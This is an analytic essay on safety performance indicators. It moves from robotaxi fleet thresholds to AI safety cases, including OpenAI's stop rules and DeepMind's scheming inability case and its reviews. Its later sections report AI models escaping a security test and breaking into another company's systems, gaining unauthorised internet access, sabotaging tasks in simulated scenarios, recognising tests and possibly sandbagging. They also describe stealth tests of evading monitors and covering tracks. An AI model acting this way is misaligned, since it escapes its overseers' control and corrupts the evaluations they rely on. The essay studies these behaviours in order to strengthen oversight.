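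Suppose the limit of 12 near misses per million km was based on a maximum of two collisions per 100 million km and the developer's estimate of one collision for every 600 near misses. After 600 near misses, the fleet has had four collisions instead of one. If the developer's estimate were right, four or more collisions would happen only about 2% of the time. The best new estimate is one collision for every 150 near misses, which lowers the limit to three near misses per million km.

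Four collisions are not many to base a limit on. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one collision per 550 near misses to one per 59, which would put the limit between 11 and about one. The developer would do well to adopt the limit of three for now and revise it as more collisions are recorded.

As a quicker check, Perren and colleagues suggest examining a sample of the events that trigger a leading measure. In one of their examples, 10% of the triggers end in a real accident, 60% are clearly dangerous situations such as near-collisions, and 30% are false positives. They conclude that the measure is seven times as useful for statistics as accidents alone, because it captures seven times as many relevant events. If the 90% of triggers that don't end in an accident were all false positives, the measure would add nothing.

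This check is good at finding triggers that go off for no reason. But using the factor of seven means treating a near-collision as equivalent to an accident, and the developer still needs to find out how well near-collisions predict accidents. Only the lagging results can show that, and a software update may change the answer. If a new version avoids most of the harmless close passes but none of the worst collisions, the old ratio will predict fewer collisions than the fleet will have.

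## Responding to a violation, and checking the indicators themselves

UL 4600 requires developers to use data on violations to improve the vehicle. Ratiu and colleagues divide the response into changes to the safety case and its indicators, to how the fleet operates, and to the vehicle. A hypothetical violation shows what this work involves and in what order to do it.

### From alarm to revised safety case

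A developer runs 400 robotaxis in a city. Its safety case claims that, at night, the vehicles detect a pedestrian in their path too late in no more than one in 1,000 encounters. "Too late" means less than 25 metres away, although the person was in plain view before that. The 25 metres come from a standard formula:

stopping distance = v × d + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, d is the delay before the brakes act and b is the braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a vehicle stops in 23 metres. The developer added two metres to be safe.

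The fleet has about 1,000 such encounters a night, and the developer checks the count every 20 nights. A fleet exactly at the claimed limit would average 20 late detections in that time. To allow for chance, the developer has set the alarm at 30, which such a fleet would reach in about 2% of periods. One period ends with 46 late detections.

Reviewers first check the data by watching all 46 recordings. Four are duplicates from an upload that ran twice, and in two the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, so no sensor could have detected them sooner. That leaves 40, still well above the alarm level. The reviewers should also watch a sample of the encounters that counted as timely, because checking just the bad results can only lower the count.

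Next, engineers look for the cause. They sort the 40 late detections by place, weather, software version and vehicle, and find that 31 come from 60 vehicles whose windscreens a garage replaced in the spring. Those vehicles had 3,000 of the encounters, so they detected pedestrians late about ten times per 1,000 encounters, compared with 0.5 for the rest of the fleet. Anyone who sorts 40 events in enough ways will find some pattern by chance, so the engineers test this one. They put the original type of glass back into ten of the vehicles and drive them past dummies on a closed track at night, alongside ten with the new glass. The new glass turns out to have a coating that dims the camera's picture. The garage fitted it because the parts list treats a windscreen as bodywork, and the same mistake could happen again with another part.

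The engineers then trace which claims lose support. The claim about late detections is false. The claim that the vehicles stop within 25 metres is still true, but it's of little use if they detect someone at 15. Both claims support a third, that the vehicles avoid pedestrians at night, which has lost its support even though the fleet has not hit anyone. The engineers also have to check other claims that rest on the same evidence. The cameras recognise cyclists and traffic lights through the same windscreen, and the tests behind the claims about recognising them used the old glass. Those claims lose support for the 60 vehicles too, even if their own indicators are all still true.

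The cause determines which restriction the fleet needs, but a temporary restriction shouldn't wait until the cause is known. As soon as the reviewers have confirmed the data, the developer limits the whole fleet to 30 km/h at night. At that speed the vehicles stop in 10 metres, and the latest of the 40 detections came at 12 metres. Once the engineers have found the cause, the 60 vehicles stop driving at night and the other 340 return to normal speed. Those 340 had nine late detections where the claim allows 17, which is good evidence that they are within the limit.

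Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of restrictions, from lowering speeds to keeping vehicles out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. They write that how quickly the developer must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen. Each night of delay brings two more late detections in this fleet, and would bring 20 in a fleet ten times the size.

The developer replaces the glass and corrects the parts list. To check the fix, it lets the 60 vehicles drive at night again, at 30 km/h, for another 20 nights. In that time they would have about 31 late detections with the faulty glass and three at the claimed limit, so the two rates are easy to tell apart.

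Restoring the old safety case would be a mistake, even though the vehicles match it again, because it did not cover the glass. The revised case adds a claim that everything the cameras look through matches the parts used in the tests. The garage's records are the evidence, and any exception violates a new indicator.

Finally, the developer reconsiders the indicators. The alarm came only at the end of the 20 nights, although the count had probably reached 30 about a week earlier. More seriously, the indicator averages over the whole fleet. If the garage had replaced 12 windscreens instead of 60, the overall rate would have been about 0.8 per 1,000, and the indicator would have stayed true with 12 dangerous vehicles on the road. The developer should therefore also compare groups of vehicles with different parts.

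### Changing the threshold

Suppose the developer had responded differently. The morning after the alarm, an engineer points out that the brakes act after 0.2 seconds, not half a second. That shortens the stopping distance to 19 metres, and adding the two spare metres gives a limit of 21. Only 28 of the 40 detections happened at less than 21 metres, which is below the alarm level, so there is no longer a violation.

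The engineer may well be right about the brakes. A developer ought to correct a threshold derived from a wrong number, whether the correction loosens or tightens it. But here somebody looked for an error only after an unwelcome result, and stopped at the first one that loosened the limit. The same formula assumes braking of 6 m/s², which is reasonable on a dry road. If the fleet also drives on wet roads where it can manage only 4 m/s², it needs 27 metres to stop even with the quicker brakes. Correcting both errors gives a limit of 29 metres, which is stricter than the one the fleet violated.

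A new limit would not have repaired the windscreens either. Investigators should finish an investigation even if the threshold turns out to be wrong, because whatever set off the alarm may still be dangerous.

A change to the system can also be a good reason to change a threshold. Denney and Pai want developers to be able to work out which safeguards they may "legitimately" relax without making operation less safe. For instance, a developer who adds a second sensor that works well in the dark might allow the camera more late detections. The new limit would apply only to vehicles with that sensor, from the day they got it, so earlier violations would still count.

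A developer who wants to keep the claim alive works in the opposite direction, starting from the count and looking for a limit above it. If the developer may do this, no count can ever refute the claim. An outsider can't see anybody's motives, but a dated record would help to tell the two kinds of change apart. It should contain:

- the original derivation of the threshold, with every number in it
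- the evidence for the correction, and whether it existed before the violation
- who proposed the change, and which results they had seen
- which other numbers in the derivation someone rechecked at the same time
- all past results, judged by both the old threshold and the new one
- every other claim that uses the corrected number
- who approved the change, and whether that person is also responsible for keeping the fleet on the road.

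The list of other claims is probably the hardest part to fake. The brake delay presumably also matters for cyclists and for cars that cut in, so a developer who corrects it only in the one place where this removes a violation will find that hard to explain innocently.

Even with a good record, it may be unclear whether a single change to a threshold was an honest correction, but a series of changes is easier to judge. If honest corrections are as likely to tighten a threshold as to loosen it, ten in a row would all loosen it about once in 1,000 cases.

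### What has to hold for indicators to work

All of this assumes that the indicators will go into violation when something is wrong, and that people will respond in time. Ratiu and colleagues treat this assumption as a claim that needs an argument of its own. Their top claim is that a developer's indicators, as part of its system for managing safety, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. They split it into three parts and then look for reasons to doubt each one:

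| Part of the argument | What has to be true | Main challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle. Leading indicators predict losses early enough. Together they cover the important parts of the safety case. | The world may be too complex and changeable for any set of indicators. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading ones predict well. The safety case may be too large to cover. |
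| Collection and analysis | The fleet reports violations dependably. Engineers analyse them in time and find the root cause of each. | A loss may follow too soon after the warning. Engineers may not find the cause precisely enough, or soon enough. |
| Response | The developer updates the safety case, the operation of the fleet and the vehicle. | The response may be late or ineffective. A restriction may be too weak. New indicators may be no better than the old ones. |

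The challenge about size is clearly right if coverage means an indicator for every claim. The safety argument for CERN's collider, for example, had about 500 nodes and 19 indicators. But an indicator for every claim is a poor goal, because many claims in a safety case concern things that hardly ever change. It is more useful to list the ways the system could cause harm and ask, for each, which indicator would go into violation first and how long before the harm that would happen.

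Nobody can guarantee enough warning, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, but a developer can estimate the chance of getting it. If one late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision, the 40 that the robotaxi fleet had before anyone checked the count give a 4% chance that it had already hit someone. Two more weeks of looking for the cause while the vehicles drove at full speed would have raised that chance to nearly 7%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fleet's target.

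Ratiu and colleagues leave unchallenged the sub-claim that the fleet collects its data dependably, because they consider it less uncertain than the others. This seems optimistic. A vehicle with a broken transmitter reports no violations, so in the data it looks the same as a vehicle that had none. A bad crash may also destroy its own recording. The absence of a violation does not prove a claim even when the data are complete, so a developer should at least count the trips for which no data arrived.

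### Indicators about indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose using meta-indicators, which monitor how well the other indicators work, to find out whether the challenges are justified in a particular fleet. The clearest one goes off when the whole system suffers a loss, such as a collision, but no indicator lower in the tree had warned of it by going into violation.

For example, in the version of the story with only 12 faulty windscreens, the indicator for late detections stays true. If one of those 12 vehicles then hits a pedestrian at night, the developer will investigate the collision in any case, but because of the meta-indicator, they must also find out why no indicator gave a warning.

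Another of their checks can reveal a problem before an accident happens, when an indicator for a high-level claim is violated but none of the indicators below it are. For instance, the vehicles might come too close to pedestrians too often, although the figures for detection, steering and braking all look fine. Either one of those figures is misleading or the safety case is missing something.

Ratiu and colleagues offer these checks as an incomplete, untested starting point that a developer would have to refine. A safety case that allows one collision per 100 million km also allows some collisions without warning, because the limits on lower-level indicators aren't zero either. One such collision is therefore reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the indicators are inadequate.

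The opposite problem is worse. With 100 indicators, at least one will almost always be in violation by chance, so a check that goes off only when all of them are true would hardly ever go off, however useless the indicators were. It would make more sense to count only violations related to the cause of the loss. Over several years, the developer could track the share of losses that came after a relevant violation and set a minimum for it. Someone other than the person who designed the indicators should decide which violations were relevant.

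### Keeping the indicators and the argument consistent

Meta-indicators reveal a gap only after something has gone wrong. Denney and Pai outline a check that engineers can make on paper. They divide a safety case into a static part, containing the arguments and the model of how accidents develop, and a dynamic part, containing the indicators and their measurements. Links connect each indicator to the claim, assumption, barrier, requirement or evidence it concerns. The two parts should be consistent, which roughly means that the indicators should express whatever is measurable in the static part, and the static part should explain why those indicators, taken together, are evidence of safety.

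This means checking in both directions. Engineers identify which indicator tests each measurable statement in the argument, and which statement each indicator tests, then check whether the numbers agree. If the argument requires the robotaxis to detect people at 25 metres, but the indicator counts only detections below 21 metres as late, the two are inconsistent. A developer who quietly loosened the indicator would create this kind of mismatch. Software could find many such mismatches, and Denney and Pai describe a preliminary implementation of their framework in AdvoCATE, their tool for building safety cases.

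Such a check would also have exposed the gap between the target and the estimated risk in their own example of the self-taxiing aircraft.

Consistency is a fairly modest standard. A safety case is still consistent if it has neither a claim nor an indicator for what a vehicle does after hitting someone. A developer could also loosen a claim and its indicator together, and they would still match. This is one reason Denney and Pai want to compare the current risk with the level somebody originally approved, which stays the same when the safety case changes.

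### Stop rules for training AI models

OpenAI has begun to write rules of this kind for training its most advanced models. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an internal security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new stop rule. When automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

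This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, just as a claim should lose its support as soon as its indicator is violated. The rule causes some unnecessary pauses, which seems acceptable when the possible harm is large. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its largest planned training run, which in August was on hold until the company had more evidence that its models behave as intended.

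The guidelines that followed in September tie stopping more closely to a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the main rules are:

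- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the safety case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
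- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause every run concerned.

The last rule is the closest to the procedure for the robotaxis, because it starts from the safety case and stops whatever depended on it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) contains a related guideline. If a model turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as its developers intended, they should be able to identify everything they used it for, such as generating data or grading answers, which is the same kind of search that the faulty windscreens required.

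The automatic pause covers the case where nobody responds to the alert, which the August rule does not cover. It would be a weak rule on its own, because a person can acknowledge an alert in a second and then spend hours deciding what to do.

Something like this may have happened on 20 September, when an AI agent in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, that was far longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

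In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. When monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A faster switch would not shorten the time people take to decide on that order, but the automatic stop avoids this delay, at least for this type of event.

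Most of these rules react to a single event, which makes them more like safety monitors than indicators. But OpenAI could use indicators to check the rules. For example, to test the claim that it stops dangerous activity in time, the company could track the share of top-priority alerts that lead to either a pause or proof of a false alarm within 30 minutes. The incident of 20 September might well have put this indicator into violation.

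The vetoes and the dissent are harder to check, because they depend on whether people feel free to object. In September OpenAI was still implementing both. The next month it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to an Associated Press report from October 2026, OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

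The three are not neutral, and their account of how colleagues feel is second-hand. But if that account is even partly right, it matters for the dissent rule whatever the reason for the dismissals, because people who fear for their jobs will probably write milder dissents. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 highly recommends metrics for safety culture. As one such metric, an AI developer could count how many dissents led to a change in a safety case or a delay to a training run. If no dissent had either effect in a year, the board could ask the people who wrote them, in confidence, what they had left out.

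## Thresholds on test scores in safety cases for AI models

OpenAI's stop rules depend on what a model does during training. To decide whether a finished model is safe to use, developers have mostly relied on tests of what it can do. They usually argue that the model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. This is called an inability argument.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch such an argument for a model that anyone can use through a free account. The aim is to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Experts decide which abilities would make such an event possible and draw a "red line" for each, and tests then check that the model crosses none of them. The reasoning goes like this:

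1. To cause the harm, a model would need a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would reach a certain score on certain tests.
3. This model scored lower.
4. Therefore it lacks the ability and cannot cause the harm.

The safety claim is that the model lacks a particular ability, so a score above the threshold violates the claim. Unlike a self-driving car, the model passes its tests by doing badly. A broken tool or confusing instructions would probably make the car fail, and someone would look into it. The same faults help an AI model pass, and so do tests that are too hard.

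### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addresses scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The top claim is that the model, as used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument therefore does not have to show that the model has no unintended goals, which would be harder.

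The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Five tests measure stealth. One requires the model to find an opportunity for subversion, remove the traces and escape detection. Another requires it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it, and a third measures whether it can sway a person's decision unnoticed. Eleven more tests measure situational awareness. In most of these, the model can finish its task only if it realises it has to change a configuration file.

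According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model had not reached either of the company's critical levels for this type of risk.

The threshold for stealth is how well people do on the same tasks, and the threshold for situational awareness is a pass rate. Phuong and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advise readers to treat the human results with caution, since only a few people took the tests and their scores varied a lot.

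The harm is supposed to require both abilities, so the top claim could still be true if one score violated its threshold. But a second threshold adds much less protection if one problem can affect both scores. Here both scores come from the same kind of test, so careless testing, or a model that did badly on purpose, could lower both at once.

### The external review

Six outsiders reviewed this safety case and published the results in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months for the whole team. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they checked its logic claim by claim, made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and built three counter-arguments.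 Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because a developer's own staff tend to favour the conclusion that it is. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision about releasing the model or had meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard, as a case supporting a decision to deploy. They also praised it as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

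The reviewers' most important objections concern the first step of the argument, which no test score can support. DeepMind cites two works, by Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues, for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers find that both works support only a weaker claim, that a model needs some awareness to deceive its overseers deliberately. Neither work establishes how much, so a model just below DeepMind's threshold might already have enough. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how its training rewards it.

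The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They give two examples of enormous damage that people caused without hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

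The second example is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers define severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's text is about scheming. Even so, the CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the argument. If an honest mistake can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate one that looks honest could too, without exceptional stealth.

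The model's surroundings can also make up for abilities it lacks. The reviewers divide a deployed AI system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and point out that DeepMind's tests examine only the language model. An employee who gives the model internal documents and broad permissions supplies much of what it must discover for itself in the tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the broader criticism that in safety cases for AI, developers call a system safe because they can't find problems at deployment. This is a fair description of an inability argument. In aerospace, testing is only one part of an argument that starts with decisions made at the design stage. AI developers have less choice, though, since they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They can still influence some of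 these abilities, for instance by changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons, and a safety case could include evidence of that.

### How much a low score shows

Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a dangerous task and never succeeds. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 attempts. If it had 1,000 opportunities in use, it would succeed about ten times. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row.

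The attempts also have to be independent. Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness involve changing a configuration file, so the reviewers think there are only about three distinct tests. A model could fail all nine for a single reason, such as being bad at using the tools provided, and those failures would be weak evidence about what it knows of its situation.

The reviewers find two of the five stealth tests informative, those on covering tracks and evading a monitor. They think two others count slightly against DeepMind's claim. In the test on swaying decisions, current models succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

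The reviewers judge that the scores moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. They chose not to put numbers on this because the estimates would have been too subjective. That seems sensible, since their main doubt is whether the tasks resemble real use, and running the same tasks more often would not resolve that doubt.

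### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated tool called Gram, which puts Gemini models into simulated work situations and looks for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditing program was set up to provoke failures. When they correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, they usually behaved more safely, although recognising the test occasionally led them to misbehave.

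Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the rate falls to 1.35%. The claim that the measured rate is below 2% would go from false to true, though the new version behaves just as badly in real use.

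Gram measures how a model tends to behave, whereas an inability argument depends on what the model could do if it tried. The corresponding danger for an inability argument is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. A model that understood that a high score would lead to restrictions would have a reason to fail. The reviewers object that DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but neither rules it out nor takes measures against it. A test of situational awareness is particularly vulnerable to sandbagging, because the models able to sandbag are the ones it is meant to detect.

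Recognising a test is also a sign of situational awareness. If a model correctly remarks that a scenario looks artificial, that is some evidence against the claim that it lacks even basic awareness, whatever it does with configuration files.

Past scores offer some protection against sandbagging. Early, weak models presumably couldn't sandbag well, so testers should be suspicious if a score rises for several versions and then drops while the model gets better at everything else. Sandbagging would be much harder to notice if the score leveled off just below the threshold.

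### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

A model may also score badly because the testers did not draw out its full ability. DeepMind lists this among the possible defeaters of its own case. A model's results depend on the prompts and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Both tend to improve after the tests. A test score therefore shows only the least that a model can do, which is not enough for an inability argument because that requires an upper limit on the model's abilities.

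Allowing more attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of success. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10). For tasks that require stealth, extra attempts help only when failures go unnoticed, because someone who catches a model deleting logs will probably not let it try again.

DeepMind's tests of situational awareness mostly cover a single session. In real use, a model may have memory that lets it piece together over many sessions what it could not work out in one. The reviewers recommend testing the whole system as people will actually use it, and ask developers to publish what they did to draw out the model's abilities. Knowing how much extra effort changes the score would also help. If another month of work on prompts and tools raised the score from two tasks to four, the first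 score reflected the testers' effort as well as the model's abilities.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In these reviews, METR communicates more with the developer than the DeepMind reviewers did. In early 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received three weeks after the date of the first version.

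METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see material that the public could not.

A reassuring result adds little confidence if the methods would probably have produced it even at a higher risk. Similarly, a metric that would have the same value whether a claim is true or false cannot support that claim. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion while finding much of the argument for it inadequate.

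### How long a test result stays valid

A safety claim that rests on the limits of a model's abilities no longer holds once the model exceeds those limits. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this with alert thresholds. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It sets each alert threshold lower than the critical level, so that a model below the threshold is unlikely to reach that level before the next regular round of tests.

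Suppose the critical level corresponds to solving eight of eleven tasks, and no model has ever gained more than three tasks between rounds. The alert threshold should be five, because we would expect a model that solves four to solve at most seven by the next round. But if a new training method brought a gain of five tasks, that model would pass the critical level with no alert. DeepMind also runs tests when it expects or sees exceptional progress. These extra tests help if someone notices the progress in time.

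Developers limit how long their conclusions hold in several ways:

- DeepMind's safety case covers "immediate successors" of the tested model within four months.
- Buhl and colleagues' sketch leaves room for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for a set amount of further training. Once the model has used up that room, the developer has to write a new safety case.
- Anthropic applied its 2025 assessment of sabotage risk to future models within a stated scope, as METR recounts.

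The reviewers consider DeepMind's four-month period too informal, because no measurement determines when the case expires. They also note that the company is working to increase some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want.

They therefore want part of the argument to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case. This would be close to what UL 4600 calls an indicator. For example, DeepMind could count how often a model in internal use alters a record to conceal something from its supervisors, and set the limit at zero. One confirmed incident would be a reason to reopen the case, whatever the model had scored in laboratory tests.

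Google DeepMind has changed its rules without settling what the thresholds mean. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called the levels for misalignment exploratory and did not connect them to any statement of acceptable risk, which left them closer to performance measures than to indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of such policies, said that DeepMind needed to explain what would count as ability or inability.

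Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model reaches this level when nobody can rule out that its capabilities significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the commentary calls it vague and says it isn't clear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level.

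### Several thresholds and frequent updates

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee and colleagues offer reusable outlines, or patterns, for such arguments. One pattern is for a system that has to meet several thresholds at once. The developer ties each threshold to a measurement, states in advance how to combine the results, and justifies which threshold takes priority if they conflict.

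How a safety case combines test scores should follow from its argument about harm. If any one of several abilities could cause a disaster on its own, a single high score violates the safety claim. If the harm requires two abilities together, as DeepMind argues, both scores must be high to violate it. An average suits neither case, because a very low score on one test could offset a dangerously high score on another.

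A second pattern is for updates. To show that a system is still acceptably safe after a change, the developer argues that:

- it followed a formal procedure for the change
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests
- the indicators stay within limits that it declared beforehand.

The second of these is weak when the tests are small. A model could go from no successes in 20 attempts to four in 20, and the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Over a series of updates, the success rate could rise a lot without any single update showing a significant increase. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, as Denney and Pai do with their risk ratio, would reveal the trend.

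The pattern also depends on someone knowing about the update. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models owned by other companies, which may change them without notice.

In the worked example, the model GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Across 200 made-up bids, the inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the model, against a limit of 5%. If these figures are shares of the bids, 2.8% is five or six bids. A true rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time, so 200 bids are too few to show confidently that the model meets the limit. The model did about as well as a person in this trial, but agreement between reviewers doesn't show that either was right.

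### A target of 1 in 10,000

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield returned to DeepMind's safety case with different colleagues to see whether a customer could use it. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describes a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

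DeepMind's case is of little use to RobotCorp. It assumes oversight within Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also covers only severe harm, which the earlier review took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp cannot accept even one death or a loss of more than $10 million.

The team therefore writes a new top claim: the probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. They divide this budget as follows:

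| Source of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |

The sum is correct, but nobody has derived the total. The team lists this as an open defeater of its own case, along with the lack of any assessment of how confident RobotCorp can be in the claim. Without a derivation, meeting the target would not show that the risk is acceptable. RobotCorp could start with its existing safety case for code written by people, work out how much risk it accepts from its own programmers, and decide whether the agent should meet the same limit or a stricter one.

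One level down, the draft also leaves no budget for one of the two ways scheming could cause harm. It allows 1 in 40,000, the entire budget for scheming, for harm through the robots' software, and nothing for harm through the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. The team says it has not yet set these shares, and it presents the whole case as unfinished. RobotCorp would use the case to decide whether to pay for more work, not whether to deploy the agent.

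The draft is more precise about when its evidence stops applying. The claim covers one combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it into the product until the agent has passed the checks again. The draft also claims that the agent neither wrote nor modified the tools that produce the evidence about its code. This matters because a model that helps build its own tests could weaken them.

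The team plans to drop DeepMind's inability argument from the next version and rely on safeguards instead, including physical limits on the robots and independent review of the agent's code. They expect inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, citing the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The new metric would be the share of planted harmful changes that the safeguards prevent or detect before the code is merged. A high score would again be evidence of safety, though the result would depend on whether the people planting the changes were as inventive as the model.

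## What measurement alone cannot show

RobotCorp could not confirm its limit of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years. RobotCorp can measure how many planted changes its safeguards catch, but converting that figure into a probability of harm requires a calculation that depends on assumptions.

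### Measured numbers and calculated ones

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* requires an indicator's metric to come from measurement rather than theory, which allows observations to contradict engineers' assumptions. Suppose engineers observe that each of two flight computers fails about once in 100,000 hours, and conclude that both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. They measured the individual rates but calculated the combined rate as (1/100,000)², which assumes that the computers fail independently. If a shared software fault crashes both once in a million hours, the calculated rate is too low by a factor of 10,000. Repeating the calculation would never reveal this error, but counting double failures might.

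The boundary is not sharp, since every rate involves some arithmetic. Dividing one count by another is harmless. The risk ratio that Denney and Pai use is a harder case, because it depends on their model of how a runway overrun develops. If the model omits a way that an aircraft could leave the runway, the ratio will omit it too. A developer can still use the ratio, but should treat the model as a separate claim and test it against the actual number of overruns.

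The rule also excludes a lot of good evidence. A proof can show that a simple emergency-stop program responds correctly to every possible input, which testing can rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's output can change abruptly between two almost identical inputs, so correct results for nearby inputs give little reassurance. But a proof covers only the program and the assumptions written into it, so it no longer applies if, for example, a worn sensor sends values that were assumed to be impossible.

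Design analysis can find a weakness, such as a shared power supply, before anything fails. Process quality is partly measurable, and a bad figure can refute a claim about the process, but a good figure is much weaker evidence that the vehicle is safe, because careful people can still build a dangerous vehicle. A safety case needs all of this evidence, and the indicators then provide a check on the conclusions drawn from it.

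### Harm too rare to count

For the most serious failures, there may be nothing to count. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure would be ten billion hours, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is a poor basis for an estimate anyway, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

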